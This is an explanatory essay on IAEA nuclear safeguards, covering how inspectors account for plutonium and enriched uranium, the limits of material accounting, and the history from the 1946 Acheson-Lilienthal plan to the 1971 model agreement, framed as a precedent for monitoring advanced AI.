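# Nuclear Inspections and Sovereignty as a Precedent for Giving Up Freedom to Prevent Catastrophe

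## What nuclear inspectors check and what a state gives up

In a nuclear inspection, officials of an international body enter a state's nuclear sites to check that nobody is turning the material there into weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does most of this work, and it calls the system of accounting, surveillance and visits "safeguards". By 30 June 2025 the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states. Few other arrangements give foreign officials a standing right to enter a country's industrial plants, take measurements and leave cameras running.

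States that accept nuclear inspection give up some freedom of action to make a catastrophe less likely, so people worried about other dangers study the arrangement. Since 2023 they have included researchers and politicians who want to monitor advanced artificial intelligence in a similar way. How far the nuclear case can guide them depends on three questions. Do such arrangements last once the fear behind them fades or a powerful state tires of them? Are they legitimate, meaning that those under inspection have good reason to accept it? How do states and firms resist, and why? Any answer has to start from what inspectors actually do, because some parts of their work take away more freedom than others.

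### Why bomb material can be counted

A nuclear bomb needs a material whose atoms split in a fast chain reaction, in practice highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and only about 0.7% uranium-235, the variety that sustains the reaction. To make uranium usable in a bomb, a state must raise the share of uranium-235 in an enrichment plant. Inspectors class uranium as highly enriched when that share is 20% or more. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, so a state makes it by irradiating uranium in a reactor, then separates it from the spent fuel in a reprocessing plant.

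Both routes require large, costly installations, and there are rather few of them. They produce a heavy metal that inspectors can weigh and whose radiation they can measure. Any kilogram that leaves one building must be accounted for in another.

To set targets, the IAEA needs to know how much material matters and how quickly a state could use it. Its 2022 safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The figure allows for losses in manufacture. The "conversion time" estimates how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005), Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives the corresponding goals for how soon inspectors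 should notice a loss and uses them to judge how well the system works.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
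| Uranium enriched below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume a state that has already built its workshops, rehearsed the process and finished the non-nuclear parts of the bomb, so most states would need longer. But the last two columns show that a well-prepared state could convert the material before inspectors are due to notice the loss. It could shape plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, while the inspectors' goal is to detect the loss within a month. For low-enriched uranium, the conversion could take as little as 3 months, and the goal is a year.

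### The agency, the treaty and the agreements

*Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured* (Di Sario, 2026) traces the idea of an international agency to a speech that US President Dwight Eisenhower gave to the UN General Assembly in 1953. The agency opened in 1957 and now has about 2,500 staff and 180 member states. From the start, it has both promoted the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checked that the use stays peaceful. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides, treats the promotional job as a reason to expect little from the checking. That argument has some merit, but help with reactors, medicine and agriculture also gave many governments a reason to let the agency in.

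The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, turned this exchange into a general bargain. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to pursue disarmament.

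Two kinds of agreement govern inspections. A comprehensive safeguards agreement covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. An Additional Protocol, which is voluntary, expands what the state must report and where inspectors may go. In mid-2025, 144 states had one in force.

The five nuclear-weapon states are exceptions to this pattern. Under a voluntary offer, each lists the facilities it is willing to open, the agency chooses among them, and the state may later remove material from the list. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, have agreements that cover only specific items, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. So the states that own nearly all the world's nuclear weapons accept the lightest inspection, and any account of legitimacy has to include this disparity.

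### An inspection cycle, step by step

The cycle begins with a declaration by the state, which fills in a questionnaire on each plant's layout, flow of material and accounting procedures. It must send the agency a preliminary version as soon as it decides to build. Inspectors compare the finished building with the drawings, because an undeclared pipe could make every later measurement worthless. The state also reports what material it holds and each change in the stock. Under a comprehensive agreement, the full procedures apply only once uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, so they do not cover mines and ore.

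The next step is the material balance. The operator divides the plant into accounting areas and, usually once a year, halts work, cleans out the equipment and measures all the nuclear material on hand. The total should match the plant's records.

Inspectors cannot always be present, so they use seals and cameras between visits. A seal on a container or door shows whether someone has opened it, though it cannot prevent them from doing so. As long as the seal is intact, inspectors need not measure the contents again. They call this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge", and it is hard to rebuild once it lapses. In June 2026, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said the first goal on returning to Iran would be to see whether the agency's seals were intact and whether any material was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*).

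During a visit, inspectors audit the ledger, count items and measure a selection of them. These checks are designed to catch known tricks. An operator might falsify the accounts, so inspectors compare them with operating records such as a reactor's power output, which indicates how much plutonium the reactor should have made. The operator might replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, which a count would miss, so inspectors also take radiation measurements. The operator might also borrow material from another plant for the day of the inspection, which is much harder if the other plant's stock is under seal.

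Inspectors also take small samples of the nuclear material, which laboratories analyse chemically to check the operator's figures. They collect environmental samples too, such as dust, in which a few particles can reveal work that the state never declared.

At headquarters, analysts combine the measurements with the state's reports, satellite images and other information. Once a year the agency reports its conclusions to its 35-nation Board of Governors, which can find a state in non-compliance and refer it to the UN Security Council. For 2024 the IAEA reached conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. It could no longer do so for the other 15 because they still had an old form of the protocol for states with little or no nuclear material.

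The IAEA does a modest amount of inspection each year. In 2025 it made nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, an average of about 16 per state. It also took nearly 1,000 samples, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) states that the agency's mission is to deter the spread of weapons "through the risk of early detection". The agency does not claim to watch everything. The same document describes a growing workload and strained budgets, and agency staff told Di Sario that inflation has been reducing the value of a flat budget.

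### What the accounts can miss

How large a risk of detection does the accounting create? The central quantity is "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is everything that came in, Y is everything that went out, and PE is the stock the operator physically finds at the end. The bracket is the closing stock expected from the records. In a place that handles countable objects, such as a power reactor with its fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and any other figure calls for an investigation. In plants that handle liquids, gases and powders, MUF is almost never zero, even when everybody is honest, because every measurement carries an error and some material sticks to the equipment. NPEC's *Unsafeguardable* therefore ranks these bulk plants as the hardest facilities to safeguard.

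Nuclear material is hardest to account for at reprocessing plants. They take in spent fuel, and the IAEA Bulletin explained in the 1970s that the fuel's plutonium content on arrival is known only from reactor calculations. The IAEA expects an error of 0.2% in the whole material balance at a uranium enrichment plant and 1% at a plutonium reprocessing plant.

At a reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and closes its books annually, the 1% error gives the balance a standard deviation, the usual measure of random scatter, of 80 kg. If inspectors will tolerate a false alarm in 5% of honest years, they have to set the alarm level 1.645 standard deviations above zero, at about 132 kg. A real loss of 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because the error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For accounting alone to meet the standard of a 95%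 chance of detection, the loss must be larger by another 1.645 standard deviations. That brings it to about 3.3 standard deviations, or 264 kg, which is 33 significant quantities. A loss of a single significant quantity, 8 kg, would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to only about 6%.

The best-known published version of this calculation gives nearly the same answer. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made it in 1990 for the plant at Rokkasho in Japan, which was to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Lyman reports the formula as E = 3.29 × δ × A, where δ is the relative measurement error and A is the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between two stocktakings. Miller's result was 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities. The difference from 264 kg comes almost entirely from the throughput, since Miller's figure implies slightly less than 7,500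 kg of plutonium a year.

Lyman openly criticizes the plutonium industry, but the calculation uses the IAEA's own error figure, which the agency has kept at 1% from Miller's time to its 2022 glossary. The agency thinks plants can achieve this standard, so a very good plant may have a smaller error. Halving the error would still leave a threshold of 132 kg. The IAEA once used E as a working target but had dropped it by 1991. Some people saw this as a tightening of standards, but Lyman suspects that it hid how poor the capability was.

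In theory, more frequent accounting makes a sudden theft much easier to detect. About 154 kg of plutonium would pass through the example plant in a week, so the detectable loss would be 3.3 times 1% of that, or roughly 5 kg, which is less than one significant quantity. Miller likewise found that weekly stocktaking could catch the sudden removal of 8 kg. But a full stocktaking takes about a week, so a plant that did one every week would have no time to operate. "Near-real-time accounting" avoids this by estimating the plutonium inside the running equipment, but the estimates have their own errors. Weekly checks can also miss a slow theft. Someone who took 2 kg a week would stay below each weekly alarm and have 104 kg by the end of the year, so inspectors also have to test the running total.

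Inspectors also use cameras and seals, which record movement instead of quantity. A hundred kilograms of nuclear material may fall within the measurement error, but somebody still has to carry it through a door or pump it down a pipe. To remove it undetected, a diverter would have to evade the cameras and seals as well as the material accounting.

Two cases that Lyman describes show how this works out in practice:

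- At a plutonium fuel plant at Tokai in Japan, the shortfall had reached about 69 kg by 1994. Powder stuck inside the equipment could account for it, but the instrument that measured the powder had an error of about 15%, too large for the IAEA to rule out the loss of a bomb's worth. The agency wanted the operator, PNC, to cut open its equipment and recover the powder. PNC balked until a pressure group made the discrepancy public. It then shut the plant, spent $100 million on the clean-up and announced in November 1996 that the shortfall was below 10 kg.
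- At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, the operator and European inspectors stated in 2001 that near-real-time accounting was fully operational. By the spring of 2005 a broken pipe had leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium inside the plant, and for eight months nobody noticed. The accounts did give the first warning, ahead of the safety instruments, but far outside the one-month goal.

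Lyman does not suggest that anyone stole plutonium in either case. The weakness is also confined to a small number of plants; in 2005 he counted Rokkasho as the only large commercial reprocessing plant under IAEA safeguards. However, the designers of the Rokkasho system credited its success mainly to open and full cooperation between the agency, the state and the operator, and Lyman infers that even a very good technical system would probably fail without it. If he is right, safeguards at such plants are weakest in the states that cause the most concern.

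### Correct and complete

These checks test whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning that the material it lists is really there. They do not test whether the declaration is complete, because the records for declared plants can balance perfectly even if the state has another plant it never declared.

For decades inspectors concentrated on the correctness of states' declarations. 2004 lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list several routes to a bomb, and traditional safeguards were fit to detect only one of them, diversion from declared plants. The IAEA acknowledges on its *Additional Protocol* page that experience in Iraq and North Korea in the early 1990s showed that it did well with declared material but was poorly equipped to find undeclared material.

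Completeness is harder to verify because inspectors cannot show that undeclared material or activity does not exist. They can only look for signs of it and report that they found none. If a state has both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, and a full evaluation finds no sign of diversion or hidden activity, the agency may draw what it calls the "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful use. It had done so for 75 states in its report on 2025 and was still evaluating another 63, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). This conclusion is not proof, and Lyman reports that the IAEA's head of safeguards admitted the protocol's powers could not guarantee that inspectors would discover every undeclared activity.

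Checking that a declaration is complete also requires the state to give up more than checking that it is correct. Inspectors check correctness by going where the state has told them the material is. To check completeness, they sometimes have to go where the state has declared nothing, and there they may come across military or commercial secrets unrelated to bombs.

### Three kinds of freedom

Governments that object to inspection usually cite sovereignty, a word that covers three separate losses. A state can lose legal independence or practical control of its territory, and people and firms can lose liberty and privacy.

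Legal independence is a state's freedom to decide what it may do. A non-nuclear-weapon state gives up the option of making a bomb and the right to keep its civilian nuclear material free from inspection. Under a comprehensive agreement, it may still use nuclear material for a non-explosive military purpose, such as powering a submarine, and safeguards do not apply while the material is in that use. The state must first inform the agency and agree on the arrangement with it.

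Practical control means deciding who enters the territory, what they see and what happens to the things on it. A container under an IAEA seal still belongs to the plant, but the plant cannot open it without leaving evidence. A state can give up legal independence but little practical control if inspectors rarely visit, while a state under constant pressure to admit them may lose much of its practical control before it signs any agreement.

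People and firms are in a different position, because they have to live with an agreement that the government signs. PNC, for example, had to close its plant and replace its equipment. To limit such burdens, the 1971 model agreement requires the agency to avoid "undue interference" in the running of facilities and to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets, in passages quoted by Nuclear Policy 101. Individual workers have less to fear from the agency itself, which has no formal say over how a state screens the staff of its nuclear plants.

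### Is a binding treaty a loss of sovereignty?

International lawyers' standard answer to the charge that such agreements take sovereignty away comes from a dispute over Germany's Kiel Canal. In March 1921 the canal's director turned away the steamship *Wimbledon*, which was carrying 4,200 tons of munitions to the Polish naval base at Danzig. Poland and Russia were formally still at war, and the director was acting under Germany's neutrality orders. But the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to the ships of all nations at peace with it. Britain, France, Italy and Japan sued. Germany replied that its rights as a neutral were an essential part of its sovereignty and that it could not have renounced them in advance.

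In *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923), the Permanent Court of International Justice agreed that a treaty restricts how a state exercises its sovereign rights, but did not consider making one an abandonment of sovereignty, because "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty." The court thought this applied even to permanent restrictions, and cited the rules for the Suez and Panama canals, which were intended to last forever. It accepted that judges should read a restriction narrowly where its meaning is in doubt, but never against its plain words. The German judge, Schucking (1923), dissented and argued for a still narrower reading, in which such a burden on a state's territory should limit its sovereignty as little as possible.

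In the court's view, a state that accepts inspectors is exercising its sovereignty. This is a good answer to the complaint about lost legal independence. It is a much weaker answer to the complaint about lost practical control, and it hardly addresses the harm to a firm whose plant has to close.

But the consent that the court relied on was Germany's signature on the Treaty of Versailles, which Germany gave as a defeated country facing the threat of renewed war. If that counts as a free exercise of sovereignty, almost any signature does. The pressure to sign nuclear agreements has varied. Most governments signed without any threat of force, but since the 1970s supplier states have made safeguards a condition of exporting reactors, fuel and listed equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states, so a government that wanted nuclear power had few other ways to get it. That looks more like a hard bargain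 than like Versailles. Consent given under pressure may still bind a state in law, but it gives the state less reason to think the arrangement fair and more reason to look for a way out when circumstances change.

Circumstances can also change after a state has freely signed an agreement. In February 2026, after American and Israeli attacks, Iran told the agency that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable", as the IAEA (2026) reported to its Board. In June, the European Union responded that Iran's agreement remained in force and that Iran could not suspend it under any circumstances.

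## 1945 to 1990: from international ownership to limited inspection

In early 1946 a group of advisers to the American government studied an arrangement much like today's safeguards, in which states run their own nuclear plants and outsiders inspect them. The advisers decided it could not work and proposed that an international body own the dangerous plants instead, but no government ever handed its plants over. By 1971 the members of the IAEA had agreed to the kind of inspection the advisers had rejected, and had limited it so that West Germany, Japan and Italy would tolerate it.

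### Why the first planners distrusted inspection

In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada announced that they wanted international control of atomic energy. They argued that the bomb was destructive on a new scale, that no adequate defence against it existed, and that no country could expect to keep it to itself. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to draft proposals. Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, headed a committee to prepare the American position, and the committee appointed five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and three company executives.

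*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) started from the fact that producing nuclear power and making bombs require many of the same steps. If states merely promised not to make bombs, each would have to take the others' word for it. The consultants therefore first tried to design a system of inspection, but they unanimously concluded that inspection could not provide security if states remained free to produce bomb material for peaceful purposes.

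They argued partly on technical grounds. Inspectors would have to watch every stage from the ore to the weapon, which would require knowing as much as the people who ran the plants. An agency that only inspected would soon fall behind, because its inspectors would not know how to look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

The consultants gave more weight to the human difficulties. Able scientists would not want a career of auditing and looking for bad faith. One estimate called for 300 inspectors at a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing it as a gas through porous barriers. Inspectors would have to question people of any rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. They would also see some industrial secrets. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

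They thought the worst problem was political. Foreign officials who checked a nation's plants every day would be questioning its good faith in front of its own citizens. Sooner or later somebody would bribe or threaten an inspector, or be accused of it. A government that suspected its rivals of cheating would also have a strong reason to start a secret programme.

The estimate of 300 inspectors assumed that inspection had to provide security by itself. The IAEA has never tried anything so intensive, and governments have tolerated its inspectors partly because those inspectors have asked for much less. The lower friction under safeguards therefore does not prove the consultants wrong.

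### What international ownership would have changed

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body with a monopoly on everything "intrinsically dangerous". They still regarded inspection as vital, but international ownership would make it far simpler. If states could mine uranium for peaceful use, inspectors would have to find out what each mine's owner intended to do with the ore. Under the monopoly, any mine not run by the Authority would be a violation, whatever its owner intended. The same would apply to reactors that make plutonium. The Authority would also do research and run plants so that its staff would recognise new methods.

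Barnard and colleagues called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235, and turning these into a weapon. The Authority would therefore take over uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives. States and firms could keep medical and scientific work with radioactive tracers, small research reactors, and large power reactors that ran on "denatured" fuel, which was mixed with something that made it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants estimated that a state that seized the fuel of such a power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons from it. They expected the Authority's plants to produce about half of all atomic power and plants open to competition to produce the rest.

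The consultants knew that the line would move as the science advanced, and denaturing was a weak point from the start. By June the American government was warning that the public had overrated it as a safety measure. The larger idea has held up better. The consultants could propose a monopoly because uranium was, as far as they knew, the only natural material that could start a chain reaction, and rich deposits were rare. They wrote that the problem would have been vastly harder if the raw material had been clay or iron.

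A state that joined would have lost both legal independence and practical control. Its government and citizens would no longer have had the right to mine their own uranium, and an international staff would have run large power stations on its soil. The United States would have lost the most in the end. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as the consultants' work is usually called, accepts in its last part that full operation would remove nearly everything that gave America its preferred position.

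The Acheson-Lilienthal Report left the timing open. The Authority would take over mines first, then production plants, then work on explosives, and the United States would release its knowledge in matching stages. Acheson's committee stressed that nothing in the plan obliged the United States to stop making bombs at the outset or on any particular date. It estimated that sharing the facts needed for the first negotiations could shorten a capable rival's five-year effort by up to a year.

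### Baruch's plan and the Soviet answer

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the international authority, with "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities and power to license and inspect the rest. His main addition was penalties, which he wanted the treaty to fix in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material, seizing one of the authority's plants or wilfully obstructing its work.

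Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto such penalties. Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a state that broke this agreement, because a government that seized one of the plants the authority was to build around the world might have a bomb within 12 months, too soon for a long debate about the response. He had little patience with objections based on sovereignty, telling the commission that "narrow sovereignty" was "today's phrase for yesterday's isolation." Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its full knowledge of production only after control was working and the penalties were in force.

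Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied five days later with his own treaty, published by the United Nations as *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). It would have banned atomic weapons and, according to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021), an account sympathetic to Moscow, required states to destroy all of them within three months. Only the United States had any then. In July Gromyko told a private meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he argued that no inspection could guarantee peace and that the only guarantee was cooperation among nations.

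Gromyko gave his fullest defence on 14 February 1947, recorded in the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records, Second Year, No. 14, 106th meeting* (1947). He objected to the order of steps in the American plan. Everyone claimed to want a ban, he said, but the United States would not sign one until the world had adopted its whole system of control, and eight months had already passed. He argued that atomic bombs were weapons for attacking cities full of civilians, and that if governments could agree to prohibit poison gas and germ warfare, they could prohibit atomic bombs at once and work out inspection afterwards. He accused the Americans of trying to preserve a monopoly and of continuing to build bombs to put political pressure on other countries.

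The gas treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, was an awkward precedent for him. It prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons, but it left states free to manufacture them and created no inspectors. It showed that governments could agree on a ban, but not how they could check that a rival had destroyed its stocks.

Gromyko conceded more on the veto than his reputation suggests. He agreed that violators should be punished, with Security Council sanctions if necessary, and that the inspecting body could make its day-to-day decisions by majority vote. But he refused to suspend the requirement that the five powers be unanimous when the Council voted on sanctions, because the Charter rested on it. He thought dropping it would mean assuming from the start that the great powers were the ones likely to cheat.

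Gromyko put the objection from sovereignty most bluntly at the meeting of 5 March 1947, listed in the UN Security Council's *Security Council official records, 2nd year* (1947). He argued that the Soviet people could not count on the goodwill of the authority's majority, and that the Soviet Union would not put the fate of its national economy in such hands. He was right that the Soviet Union would be outvoted. When the UN commission adopted the main American principles on 30 December 1946, the vote was 10 to 0, with only the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. An authority with similar membership would have decided where the Soviet Union could build power stations. American commentators nevertheless tended to see his objection as plain obstruction, and Time described a Russia afraid of "any semblance of world government".

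### Why the talks failed

Each government asked the other to take the first irreversible step. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its mines while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could detect a secret Soviet programme. Introducing inspection and disarmament in stages could have narrowed the difference between the plans, but neither side trusted the other to go on to the next stage.

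The veto attracted more attention than it deserved. Acheson later wrote that Baruch's language about punishment added nothing to a treaty and was almost certain to prevent Soviet acceptance. Punishing a great power for building a bomb would probably have meant war, whatever the voting rule. Ownership was the harder issue. In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed an international commission that would periodically inspect declared mines and plants and could investigate suspected violations, while states would keep ownership of the plants. The Western majority replied that this was far too weak, though the proposal was fairly close to the system that most of the world accepted two decades later.

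Better drafting seems unlikely to have rescued the Baruch Plan, because it is unclear whether the Soviet or the American government wanted an agreement. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet papers, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll within six weeks of Baruch's speech, and in August 1946 Congress passed a law that cut off even Britain from most atomic information.

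The commission dragged on until 1948. That June Gromyko complained at the United Nations that it had had enough time to agree at least on a ban. In the UN Security Council, Soviet Ukraine's representative, Dmitry Manuilsky, protested against an American proposal, backed by most of the commission, to suspend its work. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. From then on, any plan for abolition had to account for weapons and material already made, and in May 1955 the Soviet government itself acknowledged that a state could hide some of these from inspectors. Governments turned to the smaller task of keeping civilian nuclear aid out of weapons programmes.

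### Article XII and Bhabha's objection

The IAEA's Statute, which governments adopted in October 1956, gave the agency strong powers over the projects it assisted. Under Article XII, it could examine the design of a plant, demand operating records and approve the method for reprocessing spent fuel. It could also require a state to deposit surplus plutonium or enriched uranium with the agency. Its inspectors were to have access "at all times to all places and data", and to anyone whose job involved safeguarded material. If they found a violation, the agency could cut off its help, take back what it had supplied and report the state to the Security Council.

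Under the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968), these powers applied only where the agency had supplied the help itself, where the parties to a deal between states asked it to apply safeguards, or where a state volunteered an activity. A country that could build a reactor without outside help did not have to accept inspections.

Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's atomic programme, attacked this feature at the 1956 conference. He argued that an advanced country could accept the agency's help on one project, obey its rules there, and use what it learned in an uninspected parallel programme. A poorer country that needed help with everything would have its whole programme inspected. Safeguards would therefore burden most the states least able to make a bomb, and would divide the world into atomic haves and have-nots. Bhabha especially disliked the agency's claim over plutonium,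 since India planned to use it as fuel for later reactors. The conference compromised and let states keep the plutonium they needed for declared peaceful work.

Bhabha's reasoning was sound, though his motives were mixed, since India wanted to keep its options open. In 1956 it obtained a research reactor from Canada, with heavy water from the United States, on a promise of peaceful use and without IAEA inspectors. The plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test came from that reactor. India had benefited from the same gap in coverage that caused the real unfairness Bhabha identified. The obvious remedy was to place every state's whole nuclear programme under safeguards, and the NPT did this for all its parties except the five that already had the bomb.

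### The NPT and the fears of the industrial states

Article III of the treaty requires only the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. In return, the nuclear-weapon states promise in Article VI to negotiate in good faith towards an early end to the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament. Nobody inspects compliance with Article VI, and it has no deadline. Non-nuclear-weapon states had pressed for firmer commitments, such as a ban on all nuclear tests, but the United States and the Soviet Union, which wrote the treaty's main drafts together, were unwilling to go further.

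The most important states in the negotiation were those that could have built a bomb within a few years. Among them, West Germany, Japan and Italy had advanced industries and hoped to sell reactors and fuel. Their governments and firms worried that inspectors, some of them citizens of rival countries, would steal their designs. West Germans particularly disliked the prospect of Soviet inspectors. Stoppages and paperwork from inspections would also raise costs for German and Japanese companies, but not for their American, British and French competitors. National pride mattered too. Franz Josef Strauss, West Germany's finance minister, called the treaty a new Versailles of cosmic dimensions.

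Some of these fears were probably bargaining positions, but the commercial one seemed reasonable, because the inspected states were being asked to accept a burden from which their competitors had exempted themselves. A group at the Karlsruhe research centre in West Germany, led by the physicist Wolf Häfele, worked on a technical answer. If safeguards followed the flow of material, instruments at a few well-chosen places could do most of the monitoring, and inspectors would not need to wander through a plant. The drafters put this principle into the NPT's preamble. In 1970 the IAEA set up a committee, open to all its members, to write the detailed rules, and about 50 governments took part.

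### How the 1971 model agreement met those fears

The committee produced the model comprehensive safeguards agreement, known as INFCIRC/153. Much of it reads like a list of replies to the industrial states.

**Access.** Paragraph 76(c) of the IAEA's model agreement limits routine inspections to the plant's records and "strategic points". These are places agreed in advance for each plant, where measurements and cameras can together provide all the information needed to track the nuclear material. Until the agency and the state agree on those points, inspectors may go wherever the state's first report, or an inspection to check it, indicates that nuclear material is present. In unusual circumstances, a state can ask for tighter limits, and the two sides must then find another way for the agency to do its job.

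**Secrets.** Paragraph 5 forbids the agency to publish or pass on what it learns, except what its Board and staff need to do their work. Paragraph 8 allows it to require only the minimum information it needs. If a design is especially sensitive, inspectors must be prepared to study it on the state's premises and leave the papers there. Paragraph 46 lets a state ask for a separate accounting area around a secret process step. Inspectors then measure what enters and leaves that area but do not see the process inside.

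The agency must propose each inspector by name and nationality, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. The state may withdraw its acceptance later. The matter goes to the Board of Governors only if repeated refusals get in the way of inspections. The state's officials may accompany the inspectors if they do not cause delay. Inspectors may not operate equipment or give orders to the staff.

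**Burden.** The agency must give at least 24 hours' notice of a routine visit to plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and at least a week's notice for most others, though it may make some visits unannounced. It pays for any extra measurements and samples its inspectors request. The model also caps the total routine inspection effort according to the kind of plant and the amount of material, measured in "effective kilograms". For plutonium, this is the weight in kilograms. For enriched uranium, it is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 1,000 kg of uranium at 4% counts as 1.6 effective kilograms. In the table, E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater, and an inspector-day is one inspector on site for up to eight hours.

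| Type of facility | Most routine inspection allowed in a year | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Any with up to 5 effective kg | 1 inspection | A small laboratory |
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 inspector-days | One power reactor: 50 |
| Other plant with plutonium or uranium above 5% | 30 × √E inspector-days, or 450 if that is more | Plant handling 8,000 kg of plutonium: about 2,680 |
| Other plant | 100 + 0.4 × E inspector-days | Factory making 500 tonnes of fuel at 4%: 420 |

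The ceilings for reactors and for the larger plants are national totals, so the agency can move inspection effort from one reactor to another. If the state thinks the inspectors are concentrating unduly on one plant, it can ask for consultations.

The industrial states obtained much lighter inspection than earlier rules and proposals had provided for. A power reactor holding 80 tonnes of uranium enriched to 3% contains 72 effective kilograms. Under the system of the 1960s, inspectors had access at all times to any reactor above 60 effective kilograms. The 1971 model limits inspection of the same reactor to 50 inspector-days. In the consultants' 1946 plan, 300 inspectors working 300 days a year would have spent 90,000 inspector-days at a diffusion plant. The ceiling for the largest plutonium plant in the table is about 3% of that. The differences between the two kinds of plant are hardly large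 enough to explain the gap.

In return, the agency could now follow all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful programme, including what the country had produced itself, and the agreement would last as long as the state remained in the NPT. This removed much of the inequality Bhabha had complained of between states that needed help and states that did not. The nuclear powers remained exempt, and India never joined the treaty.

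### Special inspections in reserve

The drafters did allow the agency to inspect places beyond the strategic points. Under paragraph 73, it may make a special inspection if it considers the information from the state and from routine inspections inadequate. A special inspection can include places that routine inspectors have no right to enter.

But the procedure is slow by design. The agency and the state must first consult, and the agency then gets the additional access "in agreement with the State". If they disagree, the state can take part in a discussion at the Board, and the dispute may go to three arbitrators. Under paragraph 18, if the Board decides that some action is essential and urgent to verify that nobody has diverted material, it can require the state to act without delay, even during a dispute. The older rules were more direct, at least for material already under safeguards.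 They let the agency make a special inspection when an unforeseen event required immediate action, and explain its decision to the Board afterwards.

So the agency had a legal way to inspect a suspected secret site, but its director general would have had to accuse a member state of hiding something and persuade a majority of the Board to back him. He would also have needed evidence, but the agency had no satellite pictures of its own and did not routinely use intelligence from governments. Until the 1990s, the IAEA never used a special inspection to look for an undeclared plant.

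### Euratom and the weapon states' offers

West Germany and Italy had another reason for caution, because they already had inspectors from Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Six West European states had founded it in 1957, and its officials could enter civilian nuclear plants in every member state, including France. Its founding treaty also established a weak form of the international ownership proposed in 1946. The Community owns the plutonium and enriched uranium in its members' civilian plants, but the firms that hold the material have an almost unlimited right to use it.

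Euratom's members did not want IAEA inspectors to repeat the work of Euratom's own. The Soviet Union objected that if the IAEA simply relied on Euratom, America's allies would be inspecting themselves. In a 1973 compromise, the IAEA agreed to make full use of Euratom's work, often by observing its inspections, but kept the right to make its own measurements and reach its own conclusions. Japan then insisted on, and received, similar treatment for its national system. West Germany and Italy ratified the NPT in 1975 and Japan in 1976, years after the treaty took effect.

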